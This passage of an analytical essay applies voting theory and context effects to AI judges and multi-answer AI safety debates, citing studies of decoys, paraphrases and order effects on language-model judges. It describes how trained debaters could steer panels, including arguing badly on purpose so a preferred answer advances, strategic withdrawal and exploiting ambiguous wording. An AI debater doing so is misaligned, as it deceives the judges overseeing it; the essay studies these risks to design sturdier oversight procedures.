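| Innocent or first-degree murder only | 54% | 46% | (not on offer) |

The list made a large difference to the result, but a context effect isn't needed to explain it. With all four verdicts available, equal numbers of jurors chose the two extremes. If those who wanted a middle verdict were also evenly divided about which extreme was worse, removing the middle verdicts would give about 50 per cent each, which is close to what happened. The setter's power here is the ability to remove an answer, as the city's chair did by dropping licences from the list.

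In a larger experiment of their own, Kaplan and Simon gave 307 students a description of a fatal traffic accident and varied the evidence, the race of the victim and the verdicts on offer. About 44 per cent chose innocent when they had all four verdicts, compared with about 76 per cent when the only alternative was first-degree murder, which carried at least 25 years in prison. The share choosing first-degree murder rose too, from about 1 per cent to 24 per cent. Fixed rankings can also explain this result, since somewhat more than half of the students who would have chosen a middle verdict seem to have preferred acquittal to the harshest conviction, and the rest preferred the conviction.

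One small part of the data does look like a compromise effect. With moderately strong evidence and a white victim, one of seven students chose manslaughter when the only other option was innocent. When the list also included the two murder verdicts, which put manslaughter in the middle, six of eleven chose it. Fixed rankings cannot explain this rise, but chance can, because the comparison involves only 18 people and is the most striking of eight.

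The effect of the verdicts on offer depended on the strength of the evidence. When the evidence of guilt was weak, about 94 per cent of the students chose innocent, and the choice of verdicts made no significant difference. When it was strong, nine of the 21 students who had to choose between innocent and first-degree murder acquitted the driver, compared with only one of the 15 who had all four verdicts.

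### Decoys outside tables of numbers

The attraction effect is better evidence that rankings change, because experimenters normally look for a rise in the target's share, which could not happen if rankings were fixed. But the effect is disputed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that they could produce it when they described the options with numbers, as in the table of bids, but generally not when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported more failures to produce it that year.

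Joel Huber, one of the psychologists who discovered the attraction effect, defended it in a reply with colleagues. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, side with the defenders and cite this reply as evidence that the effect reliably appears when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. They also list reports of it in primates, frogs and amoeboid organisms, which suggests that it doesn't depend on presenting the options in a table. *Not Just for Consumers* found attraction and compromise effects in people making simple perceptual judgments.

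If the decoy effect depends on the design, an agenda setter cannot count on it whenever a worse answer is available. A judge has to notice that the decoy is worse than one answer but not the other, which is easy when each option is described by two numbers and much harder when each is two pages of argument. A panel that scores each answer for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and then compares the scores, may make decoys more effective because scores are easier to compare than arguments.

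### Unpacking "another cause"

A setter can also change a judgment by describing one possibility in more detail. Suppose a delivery robot has injured someone, and its operator must pay compensation if a software fault more likely than not caused the injury. The judge considers two possibilities, a software fault and "another cause".

According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

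*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

The theory also holds that a broad description usually gets less support than its parts get in total when someone names them. The phrase "another cause" brings few specific causes to mind, and naming a cause makes it easier to imagine.

Suppose a judge gives a software fault 6 units of support and "another cause" 4. The judge puts the probability of a software fault at 6/10, or 60 per cent, and the operator has to pay. The operator's lawyer then replaces "another cause" with brake failure, ice, interference by a pedestrian, and any other cause. If the judge gives each of these 2 units, the alternatives total 8, and the probability of a software fault falls to 6/14, or 43 per cent. The operator no longer has to pay, although nobody has produced new evidence about the accident.

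Unpacking the alternatives hurts an answer that has to pass a fixed threshold, but it may help one that only has to come first. If the judge had to name the single most likely cause, a software fault would beat each of the others by 6 to 2, and unpacking would have made its lead look larger.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich described a related effect in 2003. People who know little about a question tend to start by giving every possibility the same probability, so their answer depends on how many possibilities they have in mind. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but people gave lower probabilities to the second.

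A simple version of this idea gives a similar result for the robot. Suppose the evidence alone would lead the judge to put the robot at 60 per cent, but the judge settles halfway between that figure and an equal share for each listed cause. With two causes, the equal share is 50 per cent, so the judge settles on 55. With five causes, it is 20 per cent, so the judge settles on 40.

The two explanations can predict different results if the lawyer adds absurd causes, such as a meteorite. Under support theory, adding a cause with almost no support changes almost nothing, while the pull towards equal shares would still lower the probability the judge gives to a software fault. But when the added causes are plausible, the lower probability may be more accurate, because the judge may have forgotten about a cause such as ice.

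### Decoys and copies in front of AI judges

The clearest evidence of an attraction effect in AI judges comes from older models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested language models with a choice between brands, and Valkanova and Yordanov then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one example, two nurses apply for a job that needs decision-making and patient care equally. The first has three years' experience in decision-making and six in patient care, and the second has the reverse. A third applicant, the decoy, has two years in decision-making and five in patient care, so the first nurse is better on both counts.

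Valkanova and Yordanov asked models to choose among job candidates, and repeated each choice with the candidates in all six orders because the models favoured some positions. Adding a decoy, a candidate inferior to one of the others (the target), made the models more likely to choose the target in the six occupations tested. The one exception was GPT-4 hiring a mechanical engineer, but the effect appeared there too when the decoy's degree was changed to match the target's. The bias persisted when the instructions warned about decoys. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, which is a tendency to choose an option that falls between two extremes.

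An applicant could exploit this by sending in a second, slightly worse CV under another name. The fee proposal (D) is much like that second CV, since every judge on the robot panel ranked it just below free use (A). When the judges' rankings were fixed, D helped A under the Borda count because of how that method adds up points. If D also acted as a decoy, it could lead more judges to rank A first, which would help A under plurality rule.

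But a similar answer can also take support away from the one it resembles, as copies do under plurality rule. Psychologists call this the similarity effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and used almost 300,000 calls to have Jev classify bank customers' queries, other requests and news stories. They measured how adding an option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival.

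Every kind of added option changed the odds on the right answer. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, typically moved those odds up or down by more than 20 per cent, after allowing for random variation between identical calls. An option similar to the wrong answer raised the odds by about 10 per cent because it drew support from the wrong answer.

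A paraphrase of the wrong answer had a larger effect, shown here for the questions on which the model was torn between two answers.

| Option | Average probability before | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66% | 64% |
| Wrong answer | 34% | 24% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | (not on offer) | 12% |

The paraphrase took nearly all its support from the answer it repeated, so a single judge produced something close to vote splitting. If the model had kept the ratio between the two original answers fixed, the right answer would have fallen to about 49 per cent. Someone who wants an answer to lose could add a paraphrase of it, at least when the option with the most support wins.

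Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. This does not contradict the hiring study, because their similar options were other plausible labels. None was visibly worse than one answer on every count, as a decoy has to be. Together, the two results suggest that adding an answer like one's own helps if the judge sees it as an inferior version but may hurt if the judge sees it as a substitute.

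Long lists distorted the odds more. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically shifted by a factor of about 2.8, and accuracy fell from 85 to 81 per cent. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated part of the test on an open model. The model's choice from a long list stayed close to what its pairwise comparisons implied, but the probability it gave that choice did not. List length therefore matters most to a panel that acts on an AI judge's stated confidence. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the influence of the other options, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

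Jev classifies short texts, which is very different from judging arguments. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to judging arguments in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They asked four language models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, to choose the best of three answers to the same prompt. Sometimes two of the answers came from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama. In the comparison case, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the two related models.

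The related answer took its votes mostly from its twin. Over all prompts, adding it raised the odds of the judge choosing the outsider over the twin by about 10 per cent. Some of this increase may not be a context effect, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. A judge with fixed rankings will therefore often find that an outsider's two strongest competitors come from the same family. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was only about 3 per cent and could have been zero. The shift remained clear for two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2.

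A third answer can also reverse a judge's verdict on the other two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the other two changed. It did in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. The larger model changed the order less often, and both models changed it more often when the replaced answer came first in the list.

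Even an option with little support can change the odds between the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model answering a survey question about the importance of family. When the list includes "not at all important", which hardly ever receives any weight, the model might favour "very important" over "not very important" by 84 per cent to 7. Without that option, the figures might be 75 and 15.

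People tend to rate something higher next to poor alternatives, but an AI judge's reaction is harder to predict. According to *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), on a test of factual accuracy, Mistral-7B rated the same answer higher when it also saw correct answers from other models and lower when it saw wrong ones. Other AI judges shifted in the opposite direction. A decoy that worked when the setter tested it on one AI judge may therefore backfire with another.

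The wording of the options also affects the verdict. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), language models allocating medical care could choose one of two patients or a third option. They chose the third option in 79 per cent of trials when it was labelled "decide randomly" and in 59 per cent when it was labelled "decline to choose". This difference may reflect meaning as much as framing, since declining to choose is not the same as deciding randomly. With the label "flip a coin", which is much closer in meaning to "decide randomly", the figure was 74 per cent. Two of the models chose the third option every time, whatever its label.

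Instructions can also make a judge more likely to choose a middle option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models moral dilemmas with two opposed courses of action, a compromise and a reframed alternative. The original prompt included instructions to consider feasibility and how well each option resolved the conflict. All 12 models chose the compromise or the reframed alternative less often when the prompt was neutral.

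### When a good answer spoils the next one

When judges consider answers one at a time, each answer also affects how they judge the next. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) analyze how this could affect approval voting, where judges may approve several answers.

In one model, every judge has a fixed ranking of the answers and a cut-off below which answers are unacceptable. A judge approves an answer only if it is acceptable and better than the anchor, which is the best answer seen so far. Judges cannot withdraw an approval, so they may approve a mediocre answer that came early and reject a better one that came after their favourite.

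Suppose each judge on the robot panel finds their top two answers acceptable. Without anchoring, A would get six approvals, B seven and C five, so the city would license the robots. With anchoring, the result depends on the order in which the judges see the answers.

| Order shown to every judge | A (allow) | B (license) | C (ban) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 2 | A |
| B, C, A | 4 | 7 | 2 | B |
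| C, A, B | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

In the first row, the four judges who rank free use highest see it first and then reject licences, which they would otherwise have approved. The two who want a ban approve free use because they have not yet seen an option they prefer. The setter can again get any of the three answers, this time without any pairwise votes.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a voting rule anchor-proof if the order of presentation can never change the result. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules are those that give the same result for every set of ballots. Under any other rule, there is some situation in which changing one judge's ballot changes the result, and they show that two such ballots can always be found with an answer in common. If that answer is the judge's favourite, and the judge finds the other answers on both ballots acceptable, the judge will cast the first ballot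 under one order of presentation and the second under another. The order can therefore change the result even if only one judge is biased.

This is a worst-case result, and some panels are safe from it. Order makes no difference if each judge accepts only one answer, or if more judges rank one answer first than accept any rival. The robot panel is far from safe, since four judges rank free use first and seven accept licences.

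A setter also needs information to be sure of gaining. Under approval voting, a setter who knows nothing about the judges has no order that is sure to do at least as well as every other. For many rules, knowing how many judges accept each answer, or how many rank it first, can be enough to give the setter such an order. Without that knowledge, the obvious move for a setter willing to take a risk is to show a favourite first. Every judge who finds the favourite acceptable will then approve it and reject any answer they like less.

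The model is deliberately simple, and its authors did not test it on voters. They cite field evidence that something like it happens, including a 2025 study by Radbruch and Schiprowski in which evaluators rated candidates lower when the other candidates they saw were better. Real judges are unlikely to reject every answer that falls short of the best one so far, so the shifts in the table are probably larger than a setter could expect.

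## What a debater could control when a debate has several answers

In the examples so far, the person steering the panel has usually been a chair or someone who could add an answer to the list. In an AI debate, the debaters also have a reason to steer the panel, because training rewards them for winning. How much they can steer it depends on which parts of the agenda the rules let them control. There is little direct evidence about this, because nearly all experiments give the judge only two answers.

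### Why most experiments use two answers

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. When a question had several possible answers, they kept the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes questions about long passages, each with four answers. The researchers kept the correct answer and the wrong one that people testing the questions had found most plausible. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with one true and one false in each pair.

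Experiments are easier to run and score with two answers, because a judge who guesses is right half the time and one debater's win is always the other's loss. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a recent theory paper, similarly describes debate as two AI systems arguing about whether an AI output is correct. It also points out that an open-ended task, such as analysing data, involves many decisions with several plausible choices. A debate about one finished analysis may establish that it is acceptable, but not which of several acceptable analyses to prefer.

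Radhakrishnan was unsure how much difference the reduction made. With four answers, the judge would read four arguments and probably learn more about the passage. Radhakrishnan guessed that accuracy would be lower than with two answers, but that debate would do better relative to some of the other methods.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI debaters exploit control over the list, order or wording of several answers. The closest is *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), which tests AI models as voters. It starts from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that don't use chance. If at least three answers can win and no single voter always decides the result, then in some situation a voter will gain by casting a dishonest ballot. The elections in the test are small enough for a program to try every ballot, so the researchers know when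 a dishonest ballot would help the voter and can check whether the model finds it.

A similar test should be possible for debaters, because a program can also check every agenda for three or four answers. Until someone runs that test, we can only infer from voting theory what debaters would do with several answers.

The table compares four ways to organise such a debate.

| Design | Who chooses the list | Who chooses the order | Who controls the wording |
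|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | Organiser | Organiser, but only the order of speaking | Organiser writes the answers, debaters interpret them |
| Debaters name their own answers | Debaters | The rules, which may have them name answers in turn or together | Debaters |
| Knockout | Organiser or debaters | Organiser, unless the order follows the time of entry | Whoever enters the answer, then the debaters |
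| All answers at once | Organiser or debaters | Organiser, but only the order of speaking | Whoever enters the answer, then the debaters |

### A fixed pair

An organiser who picks the two answers can decide the result on the nine-judge robot panel by choosing which policy to leave out. The debaters can do little about this unless the rules let them object that a better answer is missing.

If one answer is correct, how hard it is to defend depends on which wrong answer it faces. Irving and colleagues measured this in an experiment with handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and the debater arguing for the false digits won if any of them succeeded.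 Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

An organiser who picked the false digit at random would therefore often pick one that was easy to refute. Kenton and colleagues' random wrong answers may also often have been easy to refute, so their results could understate how well a dishonest debater would do if it chose which wrong answer to defend.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately picked a strong rival to the correct answer for the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The debates were about detective stories, and they set the real culprit against the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most suspected. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit biases in human judgment. Among 369 participants, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence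 interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The researchers chose both suspects, so this result is about persuasion, not agenda control. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. An opponent who could point out the tactic might reduce its effect.

Debaters who cannot change the list of answers may still be able to change what the judge thinks the question means. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The other twelve were about logic puzzles, which leave less room for interpretation, and the judge's own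 faulty logic caused eleven of the errors. Kenton and colleagues looked only at mistakes, so the figures do not show how often reinterpreting a question succeeds.

This tactic could decide a vote on the robot panel. Suppose the organiser pairs free use with a ban, and the ban would win 5–4. The debater for free use says that "allowing robots" naturally means allowing city-approved operators. If the judges accept this, they are comparing licences with a ban, and "allowing robots" wins 7–2. The opposing debater could ask in reply whether an operator without approval would be free to start. The organiser could prevent the problem by defining each answer before the debate.

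As a related precaution, Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise use ambiguous language to drift towards the same position.

### Debaters who name their own answers

In the original proposal, each debater states an answer before the argument begins and cannot then switch to a better one. Both may state the same answer. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debater recommends Alaska for a holiday, hears the case for Bali, and then proposes Hawaii. That debater should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

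In the digit experiment, the liar won more than twice as often when it did not have to make this commitment. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4 per cent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 per cent. The size of the effect may be very different in debates in ordinary language.

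A majority cycle remains a problem even when debaters commit to their answers. If they name answers in turn on the robot panel, the second debater can always win, but the first can control which answer wins through the answer it names. If it wants a ban, it names free use, and an opponent who wants to win has to reply with a ban. Training that rewards only winning gives a debater no reason to steer the result this way, but a debater that cared about the city's decision might accept the loss.

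Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements as one way to remove any advantage from speaking first or second. If the debaters also name their answers simultaneously, they are playing what *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) calls the tournament game. Each player names an answer, and the one that a majority prefers wins. If there is a Condorcet winner, both debaters should name it. If not, any predictable choice can be beaten, so each debater should choose at random, and exactly one set of probabilities is best. On the robot panel, each answer should have a one-in-three chance, so the city is equally likely to end up with any of the three policies.

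The result changes if the reward depends on the margin of victory. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) describes a version in which each player's payoff is the share of voters who prefer that player's answer. The best probabilities on the robot panel are then 5/9 for free use, 3/9 for a ban and 1/9 for licences.

| How the debaters earn their reward | City allows robots | City licenses them | City bans them |
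|---|---|---|---|
| By winning the vote | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| By their share of the votes | 43% | 9% | 48% |

The organiser can therefore make licences much less likely by changing how the debaters are scored, without altering the list or the order. This calculation assumes that both debaters know the judges' rankings and that their arguments do not change those rankings.

Letting debaters choose their answers may also affect how well they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they favour, so a debater assigned an answer it disagrees with may be at a disadvantage. But if both debaters can choose freely, they may pick the same answer, and the judge may never hear the case for another.

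Researchers have tested partly open versions of debate. In Kenton and colleagues' "open debate", one debater argues for the answer it would have given on its own, and the other has to defend the remaining answer. Kenton and colleagues left a fully open choice of answers to future work.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a debate in which a proposer writes its own solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with a proposer arguing alone, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

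The critic cannot put forward a rival solution, so neither debater can create a cycle within a single debate. But an organiser who held such debates on several solutions in turn and took the first that passed would be using the successive procedure, and the order could matter again.

### Knockouts and a working tournament

In a knockout, the organiser's main power is to decide which answers face each other. With three answers, one goes straight to the final, and on the robot panel that answer wins. If the organiser follows the order of submission, a debater can secure this place by entering its answer last. Bredereck and colleagues mention submission order as one possible basis for an agenda.

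Debaters can also lose on purpose. Suppose the first debate is between free use and licences, and the winner then faces a ban. The debater for free use would win the first debate but lose the final. If it prefers licences to a ban, it can argue badly in the first debate so that licences advance and beat the ban. This has the same effect as sophisticated voting by the judges, except that the debater looks ahead instead. An organiser would find this hard to prove, since a deliberately weak argument may look like an ordinary mistake.

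Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), already ranks ideas through a tournament of pairwise debates. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it generates the hypotheses that compete. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 under Elo, the rating system used in chess. The winner of a match gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for unexpected results. One defeat doesn't eliminate a hypothesis, so the order of matches matters less than in a knockout.

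The choice of matches still matters, and here the system makes it. It is more likely to compare similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones. It compares the leading hypotheses in debates of several turns and gives the others a shorter comparison. The system also writes variations and combinations of leading ideas, which compete alongside the originals, and it looks for near-duplicates. Scientists can add their own ideas and set the criteria for judging.

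Suppose a tournament of this kind ranked the three robot policies, with every match going the way the panel's majority would vote. If each pair met equally often, all three would have about the same rating. But free use and licences both let robots operate, so a system that favours similar ideas might match them twice as often as it matched either with a ban. The ratings that best fit those results are:

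| Policy | Rating |
|---|---|
| Free use (A) | 1273 |
| Ban (C) | 1200 |
| Licences (B) | 1127 |

Free use comes first because it is matched more often against the policy it can beat. If the system instead treated licences and a ban as the similar pair, because both restrict robots, licences would come first. Whoever defines similarity could therefore influence the ranking without deciding the result of any match.

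This example depends on a cycle. If one hypothesis beats all the others, it should come out on top whichever matches the system favours, provided there are enough matches. Co-Scientist's ratings also have some outside support, since experts who did not know which system had produced each set of hypotheses preferred Co-Scientist's on average across 11 biomedical problems. Gottweis and colleagues also found that asking the judging model to stage a scientific debate reduced its position bias.

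### All the answers at once

The panel could also hear a debater for each answer and then vote once. This leaves no sequence of votes to arrange, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Under plurality rule, free use wins on the robot panel with four votes, against three for licences and two for a ban.

The debater for licences can change this result by withdrawing. The three judges who favour licences prefer a ban to free use, so the ban would then win by 5–4. The debater for licences might therefore offer to stay in the debate if the debater for free use makes a concession, such as accepting a speed limit. In a debate between two answers, withdrawing only gives the win to the other debater.

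A third debater also lets two combine against one. The debaters for licences and a ban could both attack free use, leaving its debater to answer two sets of objections. If one of the four judges who favour free use switched to licences, licences would win with four votes. The debater for a ban would gain from this only if it preferred licences to free use. If it shares the ranking of the two judges who want a ban, it prefers free use to licences, so it would do better to attack licences. If it persuaded two of the three judges who favour licences to switch to a ban, a ban and free use would tie.

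Irving and colleagues considered debates with more than two agents, though not necessarily more than two answers. In their version, a new pair of agents makes the statements at each step and the judge decides which agent in each pair won, so an agent that joins late has no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. They warn that a judge may find it hard to assess a statement in the middle of a debate, and that games with more than two players are harder to analyse. At the time, the most impressive results from training systems against copies of themselves came from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

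The order of speaking could matter too. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under other methods. Carro and colleagues had debaters argue simultaneously because earlier work suggested that speaking second gave an advantage. With three or more debaters, the organiser has more positions to assign. If debaters can enter extra answers, they can also try the copying and vote-splitting tactics that work without debate.

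### What more judges add

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be more reliable than one judge, especially if judges tend to believe arguments that fit what they already think. Carro and colleagues tested this with people and with AI models. They arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

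| Judges and method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The gains were statistically significant for people but not for the AI panels. Increasing the AI panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to their final accuracy. When three copies of the same model had to discuss the debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, though about half of that gain only made up for a slight fall during the debate itself.

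These panels chose between two statements, so no order of votes could have changed their decisions. But the results suggest how much a debate might change the rankings that an agenda setter tries to exploit. In panels of three copies, the debate mostly pushed judges further towards the view the researchers had given them. Among judges who started with the correct general view, accuracy rose from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent, and among those with the mistaken view, it fell from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent. If AI judges reacted the same way to three answers, a setter who knew their initial views could predict most of their votes.

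### Whether competing debaters restrain each other

A lone setter making proposals in real time could get the city to adopt the fee (D), even though all nine judges preferred the original rules. Two debaters who name their answers simultaneously would never name the fee if they played well. Free use beats the fee and does as well as the fee against licences and a ban, so a debater has no reason to name the fee. More generally, *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* notes that the answers worth naming in the tournament game are always in the top cycle but often make up only part of it. When every pairwise result is random, about half the answers are worth naming.

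Competition between debaters is most effective when there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A debater who names any other answer will lose to an opponent who names that one. A lone setter using the successive procedure could sometimes keep such an answer from winning, but a debater facing an opponent could not.

Taking turns making proposals offers less protection. On the robot panel, every answer loses to another, so whoever makes the last proposal can always replace the current answer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper on real-time proposals, describes a study by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which different politicians take turns proposing packages of local spending. In that study, the last proposer is in effect a dictator. Two debaters who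 alternate for a fixed number of rounds might therefore compete mainly for the last turn.

A debate could instead continue until nobody can win support for a change. Vartiainen (2014), in *Endogenous agenda formation processes with the one-deviation property*, studies a process in which a majority can keep replacing the current answer until no one challenges it. If the judges look ahead, this process can end even when every answer loses to another. Vartiainen finds the possible stopping points by repeatedly applying a version of the uncovered set, the kind of test that excludes the fee on the robot panel. Where the process stops can still depend on what happened earlier, so there can be path dependence even without a deadline.

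The best experimental evidence that debaters restrain each other comes from debates over one or two answers. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the AI system chose the correct answer on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. Weak judges often believed the system when it chose wrongly and argued alone, but were much better at noticing the mistake when it faced an opponent. However, the opponent made judges somewhat less accurate when the system had chosen correctly.

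Elasky and colleagues found a similar benefit in three pairings of a critic with a judge, where adding the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where the critic was no better than the judge, adding it made no clear difference, and judges did less checking of their own.

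An opponent who can expose a false claim may not be able to counter an agenda that favours the other debater. If a debater gets its answer into the final by entering late, the opponent has no false statement to refute. It would have to explain the cycle to the judges or propose another order, and the rules would have to allow that. Two copies of the same model may be equally skilled, which Irving and colleagues consider important for a fair debate, but they may also overlook the same tactic or missing answer.

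## Procedures that reduce the power to steer

When competing debaters cannot protect a panel from a bad agenda, the panel has to rely on its procedure. Most procedures that take power from one person, however, give some of it to someone else.

### Comparing every pair

A panel can prevent the order of votes from affecting the result by voting on every pair of answers. With m answers there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three answers need three votes, four need six and twenty need 190. A sequential pairwise vote on twenty answers needs only 19. If every comparison requires its own debate, the extra votes could take a lot of time.

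A panel that compares every pair of answers finds out whether its majorities form a cycle, which a sequential vote can hide. The order of the votes then makes no difference.

Comparing every answer with one fixed baseline takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, but it gives power to whoever picks the baseline. Xu and colleagues used an AI judge to rank 20 models by how often it preferred their answers to a baseline model's, and the ranking changed with the baseline. When they compared every model with every other instead, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

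They also found that matching a new model each time against one near its estimated strength takes about five comparisons and gives nearly the same ranking as comparing it with all 19 others. This worked with a judge whose average verdicts contained no cycle among the 20 models. On a panel with a cycle, the choice of opponents could again affect the ranking.

Yang studies another compromise, the full-amendment procedure. The panel goes through the answers in a fixed order and adopts the first one that beats all the later ones. For any order, the winner is either the same as in a sequential pairwise vote or beats that winner by a majority. The order still matters. If the chair lists the answers in the order free use, the ban, licences and the fee (D), each of the first three loses to the next, so the city adopts the fee, which nobody wants.

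### Resolving the cycle

If comparing every pair of answers reveals a cycle, the panel still needs a way to choose. Under the ranked pairs method, the panel goes through the results from the largest majority to the smallest and locks in each one unless doing so would complete a cycle.

1. Licences (B) beat a ban (C) by 7–2, so the panel locks B above C.
2. Free use (A) beats B by 6–3, so the panel locks A above B.
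3. C beats A by 5–4, but A is already above C by way of B, so the panel drops this result.

The final ranking is A, B, C, and the city allows the robots freely. The method overrules the five judges who would rather have a ban because theirs is the smallest majority, and they may not accept that reason.

If someone adds the fee, the panel locks A above D (9–0), B above C (7–2), and both A and D above B (6–3). It drops C's two 5–4 victories over A and D. The ranking is now A, D, B, C. A still wins, as Tideman intended when he designed ranked pairs to resist clones such as A and D.

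The Schulze method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain by its narrowest victory. A beats B by 6–3 and B beats C by 7–2, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 6–3. The only chain from C to A is C's direct 5–4 victory, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 5–4. A wins again, with or without the fee.

When three answers form a cycle and the majorities differ in size, ranked pairs and Schulze always agree. With four answers they may not. Nineteen judges can hold rankings that produce these results among the answers W, X, Y and Z:

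| Result | What happens under ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| Z beats W 13–6 | Locked |
| W beats Y 13–6 | Locked |
| Y beats Z 12–7 | Dropped, because Z is already above Y |
| X beats Y 12–7 | Locked |
| W beats X 11–8 | Locked |
| X beats Z 10–9 | Dropped, because Z is already above X |

Z wins under ranked pairs. Under Schulze, the chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 12–7, while the chain from Z through W to X has only 11–8, so X ranks above Z and wins. Anyone who could choose between the two methods after seeing the votes could therefore decide whether X or Z wins.

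Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, list the Wikimedia Foundation and Kubernetes, a software project, among the organisations that have used Schulze. They suggest that ranked pairs is less common because its result can depend on the rule for breaking ties between equally large majorities. Such ties are unavoidable on a small panel. Four answers make six pairs, but nine judges can produce only five winning scores, from 5–4 to 9–0, so at least two of the majorities must be the same size. Often the tie makes no difference, as with the fee, but the panel should settle its tie-breaking rule before the vote.

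A maximal lottery resolves the cycle with a draw, weighted so that no answer would beat the drawn answer on average. For the robot panel, the weights are 5/9 for free use, 3/9 for a ban and 1/9 for licences, the same probabilities that suit debaters rewarded by their share of the votes. A ban, for example, beats free use by one vote and loses to licences by five, so its average margin against the draw is 5/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 5 = 0. However, two panels with identical views may reach different decisions, and the losers have to trust the draw.

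All three methods choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### What a change to the list can still do

None of these methods protects the panel from someone who can remove an answer. If the chair strikes licences from the list, the ban wins whichever method the panel uses.

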